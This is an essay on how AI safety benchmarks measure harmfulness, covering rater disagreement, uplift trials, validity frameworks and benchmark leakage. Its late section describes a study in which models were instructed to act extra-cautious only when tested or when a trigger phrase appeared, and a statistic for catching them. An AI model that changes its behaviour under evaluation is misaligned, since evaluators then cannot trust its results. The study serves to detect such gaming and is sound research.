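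The team compared the crowd's majority verdict with the label from Google's trust and safety experts. The two differed on 34% of conversations. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" on 30% of all conversations, and the reverse was true on 4%. The experts also write the guidelines for raters, so their labels may partly reflect Google's policies, while the crowd relied more on its own sense of harm.

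Majority voting gives a 53 to 51 split the same label as a unanimous vote. It can also hide the view of an entire group, even when the answer being rated is about that group. If all 23 Black raters in DICES called an answer unsafe and the other 81 raters called it safe, the label would be "safe", with 78% agreement.

With the usual small panels, the label also depends on who happens to be on the panel. If a share $p$ of the population considers an answer unsafe, a panel of three will label it unsafe with probability

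$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3.$$

For $p = 0.3$, this is about 22%. Two teams that each recruited three raters could easily publish opposite labels for the same answer, and neither dataset would show that people disagree about it. This may be one reason benchmarks agree only weakly on hate and privacy.

Some disagreement comes from inattention or badly worded questions and isn't worth preserving. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate it from sincere disagreement. A simple compromise is to mark contested cases. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language benchmark, labels each question-answer pair "safe", "unsafe" or "disputed", and uses those labels to test chat models and automated judges.

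### Does the answer make anyone more dangerous?

Uplift is the increase in what a person can do with a model compared with public tools alone. If $Y$ measures success at a dangerous task, then

$$\text{uplift} = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{model and public tools}] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{public tools only}].$$

A refusal rate doesn't measure how much a model's answers add to what a search engine already provides. A model could answer every request on a list and provide no uplift because a search engine gives the same answers. HarmBench reports that this was the case for half of the AdvBench requests tried. Another model could refuse the whole list but still help a would-be attacker who asks harmless-looking technical questions.

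*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift for a pre-release model at Amazon. In the study, 527 people with limited scientific training wrote plans for a simulated chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. One group had the model from the start, another had only internet search, and a third planned without the model and then revised the plan with it. Experts rated the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

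The team called uplift "material" only if the model improved a rating by at least a tenth of its scale and the improvement was statistically significant. This had to hold for both new and revised plans.

| Domain | Model's help rated expert level | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |

The model's help was of almost the same quality in the chemical and radiological domains, but it gave material uplift in only one of them. A scorer that looked only at the answers could not have detected this difference. One kind of chemical uplift came close to the threshold, so "No" in the table doesn't mean the model had no effect. The ratings are forecasts, since nobody carried out a plan. Gupta and colleagues report that Amazon added safeguards before wider release and that the model then stayed below the thresholds.

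Uplift also depends on the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Most participants (89.6%) reported little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

Results in a laboratory were much weaker. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work for eight weeks with or without language models. Only 5.2% of those with models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. So few people finished that the trial couldn't rule out a twofold benefit. When all the tasks were pooled, the estimated success rate with models was 1.4 times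 the rate without them, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

A later analysis suggests that the result may already be out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined notebooks and chat records from the trial. It found that the models had often given bad advice. On one task, 60 participants with access to models had requested materials, and 27 of them used the wrong ones in their final attempt. It also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. A lack of practical skill was therefore not the only obstacle, and newer models might provide more uplift.

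*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers avoid the phrase "human uplift study" and instead state the system they tested, the outcome they measured, the people they studied and the comparison they made. Reports of refusal rates usually give only the first of these details, the system tested.

### From refusing to answering safely

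OpenAI changed its definition of success in 2025. Its earlier models had learned to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either answer fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how this could fail, using two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound. OpenAI's o3 answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded suspicious.

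The newer method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, is to judge the answer instead. Under the policy on crime, the test is now whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier. A model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work but not usable instructions. It should still refuse anyone who clearly states an intent to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

During training, each answer receives a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

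$$r = h \cdot s.$$

With invented scores for helpfulness and safety, a bare refusal might earn 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests a legitimate alternative might earn 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Full instructions for a serious crime would earn 1 × 0 = 0. But a very helpful answer with a minor violation could earn 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, slightly more than the better refusal. Whether the method encourages small violations therefore depends on how sharply they lower the safety score.

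Yuan and colleagues tested the new method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. On dual-use prompts, GPT-5's answers complied with policy 9 percentage points more often than o3's. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the team trained two otherwise similar models, one with the new method and one with the old. The new method improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on other prompts. It also made safe answers to malicious prompts more useful, by more than one point on a four-point scale.

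The team graded policy violations and harm separately. On prompts about biological risks, a grader that hadn't seen the policy rated 14.7% of GPT-5's violations as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Counting violations alone would not show this difference. OpenAI chose the prompts and wrote the policy, but outside reviewers using their own judgment also rated GPT-5 safer (90% of answers judged safe, compared with 85%) and more helpful.

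A model trained this way may look worse on a test that counts every answer as a failure, because it gives partial answers where an older model would refuse. Other researchers keep the refusal but try to make it more useful. For example, *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model's activations so its refusals include explanations and constructive alternatives.

### The case for labels without context

Labels without context take much less work to collect. CASE-Bench needed almost 19,000 judgments for 450 requests, and the main part of DICES needed 36,400 sets of ratings for 350 conversations. Teams can also easily rerun a fixed list of bare requests on every new model and compare results without first agreeing on who the imaginary user is.

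A chatbot usually can't check what users say about themselves. Anyone can claim to be a pharmacist, and a test that rewards models for believing such claims could also reward them for being easy to fool. Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem by studying only users whose purposes were harmless, but a deployed model can't be sure that its users' purposes are.

Some requests are harmful in almost any setting. *CASE-Bench* itself labels every request about child-related crimes unsafe whatever the context, following SORRY-Bench. ClearHarm's requests about weapons and malicious code were chosen for a similar reason. Labeling these requests without context loses little, but doing the same for the question about paracetamol leaves out almost everything that determines the right answer. Dataset builders could have people judge each request in a few different contexts and keep a single label only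 where the verdict stays the same.

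## What would a valid measure of harmfulness require?

A dataset would have dependable labels if it kept only the requests that people judge the same way in every context. But those labels wouldn't establish whether a model's score measures compliance with a policy, a habit of refusing or the harm the model would do in use. Social scientists have long studied attributes they can't observe directly, such as political ideology. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI researchers should adopt their methods.

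### From an idea to a number

Wallach and colleagues adapt a four-level framework by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. The table shows the four levels for an example from Wallach and colleagues and for a typical test with AdvBench.

| Level | What it contains | Text that demeans social groups | A safety test with AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by the term | All ideas of what demeans whom | "Safety" |
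| Systematized concept | An explicit definition tied to something observable | Particular patterns, such as equating a named group with animals | Missing |
| Measurement instrument | The procedure for getting a number | Annotators, their guidelines and a rule for adding up the patterns | 520 requests and a scorer |
| Measurement | The number | The total for a set of outputs | An attack success rate |

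They think AI researchers often jump from the background concept to the instrument. Someone who sets out to study safety and then downloads AdvBench makes this jump. The requests and the scorer then imply a definition that nobody has written down or defended. That didn't matter for AdvBench's original purpose, testing an attack, but it is a problem when other researchers reuse the list to measure safety.

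A written definition also helps people tell whether they disagree about what counts as harm or about how to measure it. Lawyers, songwriters and users can all help answer whether reciting song lyrics is harmful, which is a separate question from whether a judge model recognizes the lyrics. If the definition isn't written down, few outsiders will work it out from the requests and the judge's instructions.

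Wallach and colleagues add that researchers must name the population their data represent. Typical use and deliberate attacks are different populations, and a result for one may not hold for the other. *A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems* puts these choices into a template, in which a study measures the amount of a concept in a population of instances. The statement that GPT-5 scores 0.98 on HarmBench gives the amount, but readers have to guess the concept and the population.

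### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if it gives similar results each time, provided the attribute hasn't changed. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, give the example of a respected New York teacher whom a statistical model rated 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next. Validity is harder to check. They treat it as a matter of degree and divide it into seven kinds:

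| Kind of validity | Question to ask about a refusal score |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? |
| Content | Do the requests cover the harms in the definition and nothing else? |
| Convergent | Does the score agree with other measures of refusal that researchers have already validated? |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from measures of other things, such as general knowledge? |
| Predictive | Does it predict something outside the test, such as how the model answers real users? |
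| Hypothesis | Does it fit what researchers already believe, for instance that models edited to stop refusing are less safe? |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the score? |

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses the same list to examine judge models, which are measuring instruments too.

Agreement with another measure is reassuring only if that measure is sound. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It uses arrests as a stand-in for crimes, so its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that do the same, and the agreement would hide the shared flaw. Datasets modeled on AdvBench could agree with AdvBench for a similar reason.

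In another of their examples, some US hospitals used predicted treatment costs as a stand-in for medical need when choosing patients for extra care, assuming that sicker patients cost more. Black patients had often incurred lower costs for the same level of need because they had less access to care, and under one such model they made up only 18% of those selected. A refusal rate is a similar stand-in for harm prevented, and it will mislead if the requests that models readily refuse are rarely the ones that lead to harm.

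### Matching evidence to claims

One score can be good evidence for a modest claim and poor evidence for an ambitious one. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, therefore start from the claim and ask whether it concerns a criterion, which researchers can measure directly, or a construct, which they can't. Suppose a model refuses 190 of HarmBench's 200 standard requests. Someone might conclude any of the following:

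- The model refuses most of these 200 requests. This needs only an accurate scorer.
- It would refuse most new requests of the same kind. This also needs a representative sample.
- It will refuse most real users who ask for help with a crime. This needs evidence that HarmBench scores predict behavior in use.
- It has a general tendency to refuse harmful requests. This is a claim about a construct, and needs evidence that the score reflects that tendency and not something else.

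Evidence for a construct has to include more than one correlation. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that a construct gets its meaning from a network of testable relations. If a tendency to refuse harmful requests exists, it should increase with safety training, appear across unrelated lists of crimes, and have little to do with how many songs a model has memorized. If those predictions fail, researchers should revise either the test or the construct.

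Salaudeen and colleagues also accept a more practical standard, under which a score that reliably predicts an outcome is useful for predicting it even if nobody agrees on what the score measures. Checking those predictions requires a trustworthy record of the outcome, which may not exist. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies their framework but leaves out this kind of check, because loss of control has no gold-standard measure.

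*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) examines how two well-supported claims can fail to support a third that seems to follow from them. For example, one study might show that HarmBench measures a tendency to refuse single messages, and another might show that a tendency to refuse throughout long conversations reduces misuse. Both could be right, but HarmBench scores might still be weak evidence about misuse because the two tendencies differ.

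Comparing scores requires further conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues require that two attack success rates estimate comparable quantities and that each estimate be valid. To make the first condition checkable, researchers must state what counts as success, which distribution of harmful requests they mean to cover, and how the attack is run, such as the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the usual practice to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one.

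They also show how much the number of tries can matter. They sent 160 plain requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each and counted a request as successful if any answer was unsafe. The success rate was 0.83. An earlier study had reported 0.88 for its best jailbreak on the same requests, also with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, but much of the jailbreak's success may have come from the repeated tries.

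### How existing benchmarks measure up

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) checked how often benchmark papers do this kind of work. A keyword search of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences left 2,189, and GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522. Then 29 experts read those, kept 445, and answered 21 questions about each.

- 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested or unclear.
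- 12.3% took all their test items from data that happened to be easy to get, and another 27.0% did so in part.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.
- 53.4% offered some evidence of validity, and 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

Most of these benchmarks test abilities such as reasoning, so the percentages may differ for harmful-prompt datasets. But Bean and colleagues specifically note that alignment benchmarks, 8.1% of the total, often have contested targets such as "harmlessness". The coding also involved judgment. For the 46 papers that two experts reviewed, agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

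The review of 210 safety benchmarks by Yu and colleagues is more directly relevant. They coded which risks each benchmark covers, how it quantifies them, and how it connects its scores to the real world. Of the 210, 170 test known risks with predefined prompts, 33 look for new forms of understood risks, and only 2 look for unanticipated risks. The other 5 test well-documented weaknesses of machine learning that safety research tends to overlook, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data.

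In the same review, 143 benchmarks use only single exchanges, and 79 base their definitions on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they chose. Yu and colleagues treat the counts as signs of trends rather than precise figures, but a reader still couldn't use most of these benchmarks to tell a serious failure from a trivial one.

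### Six requirements

The frameworks and the problems with existing datasets point to six requirements, each of which researchers can test.

| Requirement | What goes wrong without it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A stated definition | The dataset decides what harm means | Two groups who haven't seen the dataset apply the definition to the same answers and mostly agree |
| A justified sample of requests | The score reflects an arbitrary mix of topics and styles | Researchers name the population, then check whether the conclusion survives other plausible mixes |
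| Harmless controls matched in wording | A model can pass by reacting to cue words | A classifier that only counts words can barely tell the two sets apart |
| A calibrated scorer | Differences in style look like differences in safety | Experts check the scorer's verdicts separately for every model |
| Replication on unrelated datasets | The result holds only for one team's requests | Another team writes new requests from the definition alone and gets a similar result |
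| Prediction of behavior in use | The score has no known connection to real conversations | Researchers publish a prediction before release and compare it with what happens |

A valid measure must meet all of these requirements, since even a perfectly calibrated scorer is useless if harmfulness is badly defined. The last requirement is the hardest for independent researchers to meet, because developers hold most of the records of real use.

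### A worked example: help with consumer fraud

Suppose a team wants to know how often a chat model helps people defraud consumers. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The team writes a definition with fraud investigators, consumer groups and people who have lost money to scams. An answer assists consumer fraud if it goes beyond the warnings banks publish and contains material someone could use to trick a member of the public out of money or account details. A general explanation of how a scam works therefore does not count, and neither does help with fraud against companies. Two groups apply the definition to the same 100 answers and agree on 81. Most of the disputed answers are fictional dialogue, so the team adds a rule that dialogue counts if a fraudster could use it unchanged. On 100 new answers, the groups agree on 92.

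The population is single messages in English, without a jailbreak, that ask a general-purpose chatbot for help with consumer fraud. Nobody has a complete list of these, so the team writes 1,000 requests, taking the mix of scams from crime statistics and the wording style from chat logs. Some name the crime, but many read like ordinary writing tasks.

The team also writes 500 harmless controls. One harmful request is for a text message that poses as a delivery company, and its control is for a delivery company's message warning customers about impostors. A word-count classifier has an AUROC of 0.56 on the two sets, barely above chance, so a model would gain little by reacting to vocabulary.

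The model answers each request once, and a judge model flags 105 of the 1,000 answers to harmful requests. Experts read all 105, along with a random 200 of the 895 that the judge passed. They confirm 78 of the flagged answers and find 3 harmful ones among the 200. If the judge missed harmful answers at the same rate among all 895, the share of answers that assist fraud is

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{78 + 895 \times \frac{3}{200}}{1000} \approx 9.1\%,$$

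with a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 12%. The same figures imply that the judge catches about 85% of harmful answers and wrongly flags about 3% of the rest. The team would repeat this check for any other model it wanted to compare. The model also refuses 30 of the 500 controls, or 6%.

The result depends on the mix of scams:

| Kind of scam | Requests | Answers that assist fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Posing as a bank or an official | 400 | 6% |
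| Fake shops and invoices | 300 | 10% |
| Investment scams | 200 | 9% |
| Romance scams | 100 | 19% |

If romance scams made up 40% of requests and impersonation 10%, the overall rate would be 13%. The team publishes the breakdown so that readers can recalculate the rate for their own mix of requests.

A second team, which has seen only the definition and the description of the population, writes another 1,000 requests based on victims' accounts. It gets 11%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

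Before the model's release, the first team predicts that it will assist in 6% to 14% of real conversations in which someone seeks help with consumer fraud. The developer later examines 300 such conversations, all anonymized, and finds that the model assisted in 51, or 17%, which is above the predicted range. Many users rephrased their request after a refusal, and some got help on the second or third try.

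The team can still report that the model assisted with consumer fraud in about 9% of single requests and refused 6% of similar harmless ones. But it must also report the 17%, and it can't present 9% as the rate in use. Even the 17% depends on how the developer found the conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 involves consumer fraud, finding 300 means searching about three million. An automated search could easily miss the ones that read like ordinary writing tasks.

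### Does a safety score need to measure one thing?

Defenders of broad safety scores can reasonably reply to much of this that a safety score could work like a consumer price index. The index combines the prices of bread, rent and fuel, though no single underlying trait makes them all move together. Economists need good reasons for the weights, but the prices don't have to be correlated. If a safety score worked this way, it wouldn't matter that HarmBench's copyright requests measure something different from its other requests.

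*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) sets out the two kinds of measurement involved. In a reflective model, a trait $\xi$ produces the results $x_i$. In a formative model, the results $y_i$ make up the index $\eta$:

$$x_i = \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i \qquad\qquad \eta = \sum_i \gamma_i\, y_i + \zeta .$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is how strongly result $i$ depends on the trait, $\gamma_i$ is the weight of result $i$ in the index, and $\varepsilon_i$ and $\zeta$ are error terms. Item response theory uses a reflective model, in which the trait produces the results, so researchers can drop a few items and still measure the same trait. But the meaning of an index depends on its whole set of indicators, as *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* (2025) explains, so removing rent from a price index changes what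 the index measures.

The reply is sound as far as it goes, but most safety scores don't have justified weights. Yu and colleagues suggest weighting by how often people make each kind of request:

$$\text{calibrated frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}.$$

The table applies this formula to their figures for Claude 3 Haiku, with refusal rates from AIR-BENCH 2024 and prevalence from WildChat's logs.

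| Category | Refusal rate | Requests per million | Requests not refused, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 7,900 | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59,300 | 9,014 |

(The paper gives about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, but these figures don't follow from its formula.) Weighting by prevalence alone gives sexual content most of the weight and self-harm almost none, although a bad answer about self-harm could lead to a death. An index of harm must therefore also weight by severity.

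*SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific risks, does include severity. It scores each answer as

$$S = H \cdot R \cdot \frac{E+N}{8},$$

where $H$ is the severity of the request from 1 to 5, and $R$ is 0 for a refusal and 1 otherwise. $E$ and $N$, each from 1 to 4, rate how usable the answer is and how much new risk it adds. An answer with the lowest ratings to a request of the highest severity scores 5 × 2/8 = 1.25. One with the highest ratings to a request of the lowest severity scores 1 × 8/8 = 1. The formula therefore treats the nearly useless answer as worse. That may be the right choice, but it is a judgment about values, and someone has to defend it.

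Economists can base their weights on what households spend, which gives them a common unit. Harm has no such unit, and people disagree about how a privacy violation compares with a fraud. Weights can also change what the index measures. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate answers about suicide attempts 12.5% of the time. But they estimated about 14 times as much potential harm from GPT-5.6 sol, largely because they assumed that far more teenagers use ChatGPT. A health official might want the estimate of potential harm, but a parent choosing between the two chatbots would want the rate of inadequate answers.

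An index also can't support predictions about things it leaves out. Food prices are a poor guide to next year's rent, and a fraud score likewise gives no reason to expect a model to refuse requests involving harassment. A trait underlying both would justify that expectation. Researchers assume such a trait when they use one dataset to look for a general refusal mechanism, or expect safety training on some harms to carry over to others, so they can't use the price-index reply.

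### When models know the test

Even a well-designed dataset loses value after publication. Bean and colleagues point out that benchmark items can leak into training data even when developers act in good faith, and that repeated work on one benchmark favors methods suited to it. Harmful-prompt datasets are especially vulnerable because a model can refuse a request without knowing anything about its subject. If developers train a model on AdvBench's 520 requests paired with refusals, it can refuse them all and still answer requests that differ only slightly.

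Rising scores alone don't prove that this has happened. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites an analysis of 60 popular benchmarks. On 29 of those benchmarks, the top models' scores were so close together that they could hardly be used to tell the models apart. But scores may bunch near the top because the models have improved.

New requests are a better check, but the results can be ambiguous. Most models scored lower on *AIR-BENCH Live* than on the original AIR-BENCH, which could be because they had learned the old requests or because the new version added jailbreaks. Llama 3 8B also scored lower, even though Meta released it before the original benchmark came out. A cleaner method is to write all the requests at once, publish a random half and keep the rest private. The halves start out equally hard, so if a later model refuses 98% of the public half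 and 88% of the private one, leakage is the likely reason.

A model can also recognize a test without having seen the request before. A one-line command that names a crime, for example, may look like a test. In an August 2026 study, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to detect models that behave differently under test. They told models that an evaluation was under way and that they should be as cautious as possible. They instructed some models to do this on every request, and others only in their weakest category of harm or when a trigger phrase appeared.

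The team looked for unlikely patterns, such as a model that refuses the requests most models answer but answers ones that nearly all refuse. If $\ell$ is the log-probability of a model's passes and failures, given its estimated ability, the person-fit statistic is

$$l_z = \frac{\ell - \mathbb{E}[\ell]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}},$$

and a very low value means that the pattern is improbable. With a threshold that also flagged 10% of ordinary models, this caught at least 80% of the models that were cautious only some of the time.

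The method is useful for deciding which models to examine further, but a flag is weak evidence by itself. If 5 models in 100 behaved this way, the method would catch about 4 of them and wrongly flag 9 or 10 others. It also isn't designed to catch a model that is more cautious on every test request, since that model's answers stay consistent. To catch such a model, the team compares it with its own earlier results. The tested models changed their behavior because researchers told them to, and a model that recognized a test by itself might change in ways that are harder to spot.

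### What laws and standards leave open

These choices matter more when a score has legal consequences. Salaudeen and colleagues note that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and that developers of the riskier models have more obligations. But referring to benchmarks doesn't determine which requests to use, what counts as a failure, how many tries to allow or how to combine the results.

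*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), a tool for organizing evidence under the Act's Code of Practice, shows how much can depend on such choices. Its users decide whether to average a model's results across test conditions or count only the worst result for each item. They also choose a weight $w$ from 0 to 1 in the formula

$$\text{score}(w) = s^{\,1-w}\,(100-c)^{\,w},$$

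where $s$ is the model's safety score and $c$ its capability, both out of 100. The idea is that a more capable model could do more damage. Take an invented Model A with a safety score of 90 and a capability of 70, and Model B with 75 and 30. With $w = 0$, A leads by 90 to 75. With $w = 0.5$, B leads by about 72 to 52.

Standards can also leave the definition of harm open, so de Sá and colleagues had to add their own harm categories to NIST's framework. Ulurmak and Kurban examined ten frontier models and found that the developers did not consistently apply any shared protocol covering several aspects of safety.

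If a law specified a particular dataset, developers could train on it, and the dataset would soon be out of date. A rule could instead require developers to publish their definition, the source of their requests and their scorer's error rates for each model. It could also require an independent body to hold a private set of requests and replace it regularly. Checking predictions against real use would involve reading private conversations, so the rule would also have to specify who may read them and under what safeguards.
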